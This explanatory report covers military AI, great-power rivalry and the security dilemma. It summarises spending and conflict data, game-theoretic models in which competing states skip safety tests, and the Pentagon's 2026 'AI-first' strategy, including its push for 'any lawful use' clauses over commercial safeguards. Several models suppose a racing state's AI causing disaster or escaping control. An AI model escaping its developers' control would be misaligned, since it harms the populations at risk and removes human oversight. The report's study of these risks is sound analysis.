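# Isolationist and Militarised States, Great-Power Rivalry and the Deployment of AI

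## Isolationism, militarisation and the security uses of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that would otherwise require human perception or reasoning, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or writing a program. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police forces use it to find targets, steer drones, read intercepted messages, break into computer networks and watch public places. Many of the governments most advanced in these uses are also building up their militaries, and some are closing their economies or face sanctions that isolate them. Their officials often justify rapid adoption by saying that a rival might develop the same capabilities first.

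It is harder to establish whether rivalry makes the use of AI more dangerous, because governments may also buy AI to save money, replace soldiers they cannot recruit or control their own population. The most important rivals are the great powers, the states able to affect security worldwide, which today are mainly the United States, China and Russia.

### Isolationist, nationalist and militarised states

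An isolationist state withdraws from trade, alliances or international bodies, by choice or under sanctions. A nationalist state ranks its nation's interests and identity above its obligations to other countries and shared institutions. A militarised state gives its armed forces a large or growing share of money, industry and political influence. These traits are distinct, but North Korea has all three. It trades with very few partners, teaches national self-reliance as doctrine, and puts its army and nuclear weapons ahead of nearly everything else.

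Germany is arming without isolating itself, working alongside its neighbours in NATO and the European Union. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), puts German military spending at $114 billion, 24 per cent more than a year earlier and above 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) for the first time since 1990. Germany loosened its borrowing rules to pay for the increase. India's governing party is openly nationalist, yet the country trades widely, and its economy has grown faster than its military budget, so the military's share of GDP fell from 2.5 per cent in 2016 to 2.3 per cent in 2025. Russia's isolation comes largely from Western sanctions and is incomplete. SIPRI describes Russia importing advanced components from or through countries that have not joined the sanctions, often at higher prices.

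Whether the United States is isolationist is disputed, and "unilateralist" is probably more accurate. The isolationist label seems to fit its trade policy and its treatment of international bodies, but not its use of force. The Trump administration has withdrawn the country from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and in April 2025 it announced a baseline tariff of 10 per cent on imports from nearly every country. It also allocated no supplementary defence funds for military aid to Ukraine in 2025. But the same government bombed Iran in 2025 and went to war with it in 2026. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, names the United States among the parties to the widening Middle Eastern confrontations of 2025. According to SIPRI, US strategy aims at military dominance in the Western Hemisphere and at deterring China in the Indo-Pacific, and President Trump has called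 on Taiwan to raise its military spending to 10 per cent of GDP. The distinction matters for military AI because a country that intended to avoid conflicts abroad would have little use for software that selects targets on another continent.

### How much has changed

World military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, reaching $2,887 billion, according to SIPRI. After inflation, it was 41 per cent higher than in 2016. Growth slowed to 2.9 per cent, from 9.7 per cent in 2024, as a sharp cut in US military aid held down the total. Outside the United States, spending grew by 9.2 per cent.

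Totals are a poor guide to militarisation, which is a matter of shares. SIPRI's figures for selected countries look like this:

| Country | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Real change, 2016–25 | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | 336 | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia (estimate) | 190 | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
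| Germany | 114 | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Ukraine (estimate) | 84.1 | +1,501% | 3.7% | 40% |
| Japan | 62.2 | +61% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Israel | 48.3 | +120% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Poland | 46.8 | +207% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

Among the great powers, only Russia became more militarised by this measure. China's military budget grew by more than half, but its share of GDP did not change. China's neighbours may not find that reassuring, since they have to plan for its ships and missiles whatever share of GDP it spends on them.

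The data on military spending have large gaps. SIPRI's regional totals leave out North Korea, Syria, Venezuela and the United Arab Emirates, among others, and SIPRI deliberately excludes policing and veterans' benefits. Russia keeps about 79 per cent of its national defence budget secret. Iran pays for part of its drone and missile programmes outside its official budget, often with oil revenue. None of these figures separates AI spending from other spending.

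Armed conflict has risen too. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) calls a conflict state-based when at least one side is a government and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (Uppsala University, 2026) reports 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. There were 49 in 2017 (Pettersson and Eck, *Organized violence, 1989–2017*, 2018), 59 in 2023 and 61 in 2024 (Uppsala University, *UCDP: Sharp increase in conflicts and wars*, 2025). Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025.

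A count of this kind gives the war between Russia and Ukraine, with at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, the same weight as a border clash. The death totals are also uncertain. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same Uppsala data but reports more than 255,000 deaths for 2025, while Uppsala gives about 244,600. More importantly, no two great powers fought each other directly. The interstate conflicts include India against Pakistan and Thailand against Cambodia, which have long histories of their own. The rise is therefore good evidence that the world has become more violent, but rather weak evidence about great-power rivalry.

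Trade barriers are harder to measure with a single number. An average tariff leaves out sanctions and export controls (legal limits on selling or sharing a technology abroad). A count of new restrictions gives a duty on one grade of steel the same weight as a tariff on all imports. Better evidence comes from specific decisions, such as the US tariffs of 2025, the Western sanctions on Russia and the US limits on selling advanced chips to China. None of these existed in anything like its present form in 2016. They show that large economies have raised barriers against one another, but not that the world as a whole trades less.

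The usual source on autocracy is the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which relies on the judgements of thousands of country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies at the end of 2025, though some are so close to the dividing line that the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from half in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025. The level of democracy has fallen by 10 per cent from its 2012 peak when countries are weighted equally, and by 30 per cent from its 2003 peak when they are weighted by population. India explains much of the difference. Our World in Data estimates that 3.9 billion people had democratic rights in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025, and India alone has 1.4 billion people. V-Dem's index measures how countries govern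 themselves, so it does not show whether they arm, close their markets or threaten anyone.

### What states use AI for

Most attention to the security uses of AI goes to weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many of the drones flown over Ukraine do not meet that definition. Katja Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, notes that AI there mainly helps drone pilots lock on to targets and get round jamming of their radio signals.

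A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. Human control means a real ability to understand, refuse or stop what the machine does, and a person can formally approve recommendations without having it. Whether they have it depends on things like how many recommendations arrive in an hour and how much they can see of the reasons behind them.

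Intelligence analysts use software to sort more satellite images, intercepted calls and captured documents than any staff could review. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let them question this material in ordinary language. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, now offers commercial models to its three million staff. Some of these are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Using them raises the problem of alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Analysis is hard to separate from decision support, since a summary of who lives in a building can become the reason for striking it.

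Cyber operations use AI to search software for flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can use to break in. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that defending a large codebase is like defending a castle with miles of wall, where the attacker needs only one unlocked door. He thought automated searching could narrow the attacker's advantage if defenders install the repairs, which they often fail to do.

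AI can also aid domestic surveillance by using cameras, phone records and biometric files to follow individuals. Scharre pointed to the Chinese state's collection of biometric and genetic data on its citizens and to the growing use of AI in its cameras. Because SIPRI leaves out policing, a government can build extensive domestic surveillance that doesn't appear in the military spending figures.

Some officials and companies talk about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, as a further goal. The Trump administration also uses the word, or the abbreviation "SI", for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of a superintelligence race may only mean a race to develop AI.

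### The security dilemma

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. They respond with similar steps, and the first state may end up no better protected than before. This can happen even if nobody wants a war. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, added that making a rival less secure can be sensible, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival's response cancels the gain or leaves both sides worse off.

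Scharre applied the idea to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). His main example is speed, because machines react faster than people. If one side lets its machines fire without waiting for a human, the other has to choose between losing exchanges and doing the same, and both may end up with forces that move faster than their leaders can follow. The conflict could then become wider or more violent before anyone had decided to escalate it. Something similar but milder has happened in stock markets, where high-speed automated trading contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but states have no regulator above them to impose a similar halt.

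Secrecy adds to the danger. Foreign observers can count warships in a harbour, but it is very hard for them to tell whether a drone needs a human signal before it attacks, so a cautious planner will assume that it does not. The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons, where stability depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a state builds software to track ordinary submarines, its rival might see it as a threat to the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles.

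Scharre also worries that governments that believe they are in a race may field systems before they have finished testing them, a trade-off that game theorists have also modelled. His historical example is the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. During its development, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline. That explanation does not involve a foreign competitor, so skipped tests are not by themselves evidence of rivalry.

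### Is there an AI arms race?

An arms race, which is narrower than a security dilemma, is a competitive build-up in which each side arms faster because the other does. Scharre argues that military AI does not meet this definition. Part of his argument is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, but most of it concerns spending. He takes his test from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved the term for abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more roughly comparable states at the same time, caused by the rivalry itself. Wallace defined normal growth as 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, whereas growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. Scharre compared these rates with an estimate that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

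He still held this view in October 2025, when he put the share at about 1 per cent and told 80,000 Hours that this was "not even a priority". He saw the competition as one of adoption, because a laboratory lead of six to twelve months is worth very little if the US armed forces are five years or more behind the frontier in using AI. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) also rejects the arms-race label, partly because it considers AI a software tool that is hard to make lethal. The drone war in Ukraine casts doubt on the claim about lethality.

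For the United States and China, total budgets still support Scharre's argument. In 2025 US spending fell by 7.5 per cent and Chinese spending rose by 7.4 per cent. Over 2016–25, SIPRI's figures imply annual growth of about 5.5 per cent for China and little more than 1 per cent for the United States. Russia and the countries to its west come closer to Wallace's threshold, at roughly 7 to 8 per cent a year on each side, and spending in Central and Western Europe rose by 16 per cent in 2025. SIPRI attributes Europe's rise mainly to the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection.

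The share of US defence spending that goes to AI may be rising. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 is 42 per cent larger than the previous year's budget. The request includes $102.5 billion for what the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists as next-generation technology and autonomy. Of this, $46 billion would pay for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That infrastructure alone is about 3 per cent of the whole request, several times the share Scharre found for 2020.

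By mid-October 2026, however, Congress had not approved the $350 billion package that contains this money, and the House had proposed $60 billion instead, largely for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, as MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* reported. Little of the drone money is specifically for AI. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* puts the drone total at $53.6 billion, of which only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy"; most of the rest would buy uncrewed systems, defences against drones, and logistics. Even the Senate Appropriations Committee's own record budget is 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average, according to its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

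So Scharre is still right about money spent. If Congress granted the full request, the United States would easily meet its half of Wallace's test, but the test also requires a second state to do the same in response, and China publishes no comparable figure for military AI. Budgets are also less clearly the right measure than they were in 2021. Private companies now fund most of the development of the models that armed forces then adapt, so a state could change how it fights quite radically without much increase in its defence spending.

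### More than two competitors

Bego's paper for Chatham House argues that defence investment is bringing more countries into an AI race usually assumed to be between two, and may in time produce a multipolar field, in which no one or two countries dominate. High military spending gives local AI firms a large customer. Firms and skilled workers then cluster, and some of what they build is put to civilian use, much as Silicon Valley grew out of Cold War defence contracts. Combat experience also helps. Ukraine tests and revises its drones at the front, and Gulf states and the US military have asked its experts for help against Iranian drones.

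Distrust also leads governments to pay for "sovereign" alternatives to American or Chinese technology, even less mature ones, because they fear losing access. Foreign customers trust AI companies less as those companies move closer to their own countries' armed forces. Bego suggests that if investors lose faith in very expensive frontier models, attention may shift to cheaper open-source systems, which smaller countries can afford to adapt.

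Her figures support part of this. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, by one estimate, more than double the total for 2024. In the EU, venture capital investment in military and dual-use AI (AI with both civilian and military uses) grew by around 80 per cent in a year, but from a low base. US investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all the European NATO countries together. The large American technology companies put more than $300 billion into data centres and other infrastructure in 2025.

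On those numbers, more countries are becoming competitive in drones and other applications of AI, but this is much less true of frontier models. Bego agrees, and treats the race to the frontier separately from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. She describes her projections as speculative and assumes fairly steady technical progress. Her paper does not cover artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most kinds of work. If the most capable models get so far ahead of the others that they decide wars, a country with good drones and a second-rate model will still be behind.

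Having more competitors would not obviously make AI development safer. Bego warns that governments and AI companies that come to depend on each other may feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems. With more states competing, more of them would also see each other's programmes as threats, and any agreement on limits would need the consent of more governments.

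## When competition between states lowers safety: a simple model

Suppose two rival states are each trying to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each can test its system fully or skip some tests to save time, and must decide without knowing what the other has decided. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps explain why both might skip tests even if both would prefer that neither did.

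### A worked example

If both states are careful or both are hasty, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one is hasty and the other careful, the hasty one wins 90 per cent of the time. A careful winner's system always works, but a hasty winner's system has probability d of causing a disaster that ruins both states. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a rival whose system works is worth L, which is between 0 and 1. A low L means that the states are hostile, since each thinks that living under the other's dominance would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

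Take d = 0.2 and L = 0.2. On average, the states can expect the following:

- If both are careful, each gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.
- A hasty state facing a careful one gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 from its own safe wins and 0.1 × 0.2 from its rival's, or 0.74 in all.
- A careful state facing a hasty one gets 0.1 × 1 from its own wins and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 from its rival's safe wins, or 0.244.
- If both are hasty, each gets 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, because one time in five the winner ruins them both.

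Each state does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.74 instead of 0.60 if the rival is careful, and 0.48 instead of 0.244 if the rival is hasty. Both states therefore choose haste and get 0.48 each, when they could have had 0.60 each by being careful. Their chances of winning are still even, so the race has only added a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and its name comes from a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. Promising to be careful would not solve the two states' problem, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

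The game changes if the states are less hostile or the danger is greater:

| | d = 0.2, L = 0.2 | d = 0.2, L = 0.8 | d = 0.5, L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Hasty against a careful rival | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Careful against a hasty rival | 0.244 | 0.676 | 0.19 |
| Both hasty | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game |

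With L = 0.8, a state facing a careful rival gets 0.90 by being careful too and only 0.80 by rushing, so neither has a reason to change once both are careful. The same is true if both rush, since a state that turned careful alone would drop from 0.72 to 0.676. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to be careful as long as it is sure enough that the other will be. Raising the danger to d = 0.5 has the same effect even between states that remain very hostile.

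When its rival is careful, a state gets (1 + L)/2 from care and 0.9(1 − d) + 0.1L from haste. Care is therefore at least as good as haste when L is at least 1 − 2.25d. If d is 0.2, L must be at least 0.55, and if L is 0.2, d must be at least about 0.36. The more two governments dread each other's victory, the more dangerous they have to think haste is before they will choose care.

Both numbers are beliefs, and governments may not share them. Suppose L = 0.2 for both, but one government puts d at 0.2 and the other at 0.5. The more optimistic government will rush whatever the other does. If the more worried one knows this, it will rush too, even though it thinks the race has an even chance of ruining it, because by its own estimate it gets 0.30 by rushing and 0.19 by being careful.

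The trust a state needs also depends on the payoffs. When L = 0.8 and d = 0.2, a state should choose care if it thinks its rival is at least 31 per cent likely to be careful. When L = 0.2 and d = 0.5, that threshold rises to about 46 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust is enough, so inspections that only reveal what the rival is doing would not stop the race. The states would also need penalties for haste or some way of making defeat less frightening.

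### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier and more general version, which is the starting point for most later models of AI races. Any number of teams, n, compete, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Each team also has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

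A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so e equals 1 − L in the worked example. A team gains little by cutting precautions when µ is large, because skill mostly decides the race, but when µ is small a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilled one.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain, εse/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/n, which gives a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Below that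 maximum, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a few sample values:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
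|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A leader that knows a strong rival is close behind cuts safety just enough to stay ahead, but has no particular reason to do so without that information.

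That is a poor argument for secrecy between governments, because the teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a developer that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Their players are companies, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments constantly revise their programmes, so Fudenberg and Koh's model probably fits them better. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

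### Races to minimal safety and reasons to stop

Later papers disagree about where such a race leads. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that states care about their capability relative to their rivals', and expect them to spend only the bare minimum on alignment. They argue more broadly that machines can do more and more work cheaply, but people have limited time to verify it, so anyone under competitive pressure is tempted to deploy unverified systems and let others bear part of the risk.

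A larger number of competitors may add to that pressure. According to the survey of earlier models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) considers AI harder to govern than nuclear weapons. But one of Dasdan's five conditions for a "structural tragedy" is that racing is the better choice whatever others do, and the conclusion depends on accepting that condition. Dasdan's main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is good evidence that states at war will not give up a weapon they need, but weaker evidence about systems that, unlike drones, would ruin both sides if they failed.

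Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk, based on surveys of AI researchers, that the winner loses control of its system. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C, which can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat.

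Depending on these values, the states end up in one of four "worlds". In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", which is the assurance game, both would rather pause, but each fears the other will not. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the leading state pauses, while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

In the paper's model, whether a state races or pauses depends partly on C, which is how bad it thinks losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If C is below about 1.6, both race and neither will join a moratorium. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in the assurance game, and above 8.9 each will pause even if the other carries on. If the uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed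 is then a less reliable way to win.

The more pessimistic papers differ from this one on whether a disaster can do a racing state more harm than getting ahead does it good. Suppose, as an extreme case of the worked example, that each state cares only about the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. A disaster leaves the two level, just as mutual care does, so it no longer counts as a loss. Haste is then the better choice until d reaches about 89 per cent. If states also care about their own survival, a much smaller danger is enough to deter them from haste.

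A company may be able to leave most of the damage to others, but it is hard to believe that any government would be indifferent to its own country's destruction as long as its rival was destroyed too. Roussel and colleagues' assumption is therefore the more plausible one for states. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is less convincing. It consists of open letters, polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park, the safety institutes that followed and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They also define a "pause" rather generously, since a paused state can still win and its system is then certain to be safe. If slowing down left some risk, the case for pausing would be weaker.

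A moratorium can be rational in other models too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the question to a single comparison in their RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Let A be the value of getting there first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful state beats a hasty one, and c the harm to each state if either is hasty. The states face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. With A = 1, B = 0.2 and x = 0.1, the dividing line is c = 0.32.

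In a second version, Abraham and colleagues let the two states choose again in every round until one of them succeeds. Restraint then also depends on the benefits of careful development before the final breakthrough, and it is easier to sustain if that breakthrough is unlikely to come soon. Each state can threaten to race forever if the other breaks the agreement, but the threat is useless unless each can detect the other's cheating. Root (2026), another RAND author, likewise found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that cooperation becomes possible once a model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

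Fudenberg and Koh found three zones of disaster risk. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in their main analysis. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk, only restraint is stable. The worked example has the same pattern. With L = 0.2, both states choose haste when d is below about 0.36, either outcome is stable from there up to about 0.76, and above that care is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

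A different argument, in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), starts from the beliefs of people who want to race. They usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a rival has every reason to fear being second, and a race makes war between great powers more likely. Katzke and Futerman think a race would also make loss of control more likely and weaken liberal democracy. They conclude that states which put survival first are in a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. This conclusion depends on both governments seeing the danger, and the example with two different values of d shows that they may not.

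### Evidence from experiments

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether people behave like the players in these models, using the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or move one and a half steps unsafely and earn more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

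The preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. After an opponent's unsafe move, the odds that a player would also choose unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest versions of the analysis.

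The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. Being ahead made players safer to a statistically significant degree in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed. Since the risk fell only on the player who took it, the experiment cannot show how people treat a disaster they would share with a rival.

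Gallup found that 39 per cent of Americans supported US development of autonomous weapons that use AI, and 48 per cent opposed it. When it asked what they would think if other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 per cent. The headline mentions China, but the results as Gallup describes them concern other nations in general. Gallup compared answers to two questions, not two randomly chosen groups, so the wording of the second question may account for some of the change.

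Randomised experiments give a more mixed picture:

- In *AI on the Battlefield?*, which used a sample of 2,500 Americans, news that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for them. This was true of allies as well as rivals, so fear of an enemy cannot be the whole explanation. Competition did not change support for international limits.
- GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from 2019, tested several short messages about competition with China. Most of them did little. One, which warned about the risks of an arms race, cut agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent.
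- Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, and in similar ways across the four countries.

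An older dispute shows how much the survey question matters. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he presented them as militarily necessary. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Charli Carpenter objected that leading questions can almost always produce the answer a researcher wants. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz denied that the design was biased and added that people with unformed opinions give unstable answers to open questions. Both points seem fair. Horowitz's experiment is decent evidence that people respond to an argument from necessity, but weaker evidence of what they would think after hearing the other side.

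In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland gave 1,202 American adults briefings and arguments on both sides. Afterwards, 74 per cent favoured working for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Taken with Gallup's results, this looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, because many Americans seem willing to build the weapons if other countries do and to give them up if other countries do.

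People can also support a weapon without wanting to rush it. A poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons, partly as a defence against enemies who might use them, but only 21 per cent supported both developing and deploying them. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent would put speed first. The surveys support the idea that rivalry makes people more willing to acquire such weapons, but provide no evidence that it makes them want less testing. Most of the respondents are American, and none of the polls targeted the officials who make the decisions.

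### What the models leave out

In the worked example, haste harms a state only if it wins and then causes a disaster. Real weapons can fail long before that. An unreliable drone may hit its owner's troops, and the V-22 Osprey crash killed American marines with no enemy involved. Suppose that haste lowers a state's payoff by an extra amount, f, whoever wins. With d = 0.2 and L = 0.2, an f above 0.14 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and above about 0.24 a state does better to be careful even if its rival is not. Armed forces therefore have their own reasons to test a weapon, and these reasons should be stronger for a targeting system that they will use every day than for a distant breakthrough.

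Most of the models also assume that the race ends when one competitor wins. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence, and Roussel and colleagues end the game as soon as somebody succeeds, although they acknowledge that the loser might carry on. Military AI, however, develops mostly through a long series of upgrades. A state that loses one round can copy the winner or find a countermeasure, which makes L higher than it would be in a race for one decisive prize. But states also face the temptation to cut tests short with every upgrade.

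The models treat each state as one person with one set of aims, but a government is made up of people whose aims differ. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American president's party, which has to win an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer programme that finishes later. The officer who wants a weapon by a certain date may not be the one who has to use it. People within a government also argue about the beliefs that set d and L. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread through American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that AI matching human abilities was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. The last idea amounts to a very low L. Companies that sell AI to the government can profit from a race whichever country wins, so they have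 an interest in persuading officials that L is low even if it isn't.

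## The Pentagon's AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defence, has turned the idea that the fastest side wins into official policy. In a six-page AI strategy memorandum sent to senior leaders on 9 January 2026, he called military AI a race and told the Department of War to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Seven weeks later he moved to blacklist Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it would not drop two limits on how the armed forces could use them.

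### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth began with seven "pace-setting projects", each under one leader who has to show progress every month:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for battle management and decision support. Their work would run from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the sequence that starts with finding a target and ends with striking it.
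- Ender's Foundry speeds up the use of AI in combat simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant would replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure". Hegseth did not explain what that means in practice.
- GenAI.mil gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models.
- Enterprise Agents draws up a playbook for using AI agents in office work.

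Most of his other orders came with deadlines:

| Order | Time allowed | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every service, command and agency picks at least three more AI projects to speed up | 30 days | 8 February |
| The services and other components hand over catalogues of their data | 30 days | 8 February |
| Components submit plans for hiring AI specialists | 60 days | 10 March |
| The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the department's AI work, sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 90 days | 9 April |
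| Every contract for AI services includes an "any lawful use" clause | 180 days | 8 July |
| The seven projects give their first demonstrations | Six months | 9 July |

Hegseth also told the CDAO to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for testing, and a targeting or planning tool that worked well with one model may behave differently with the next.

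Under an "any lawful use" clause, a supplier cannot forbid any use the law allows. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, warned that such clauses would create tension with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI.

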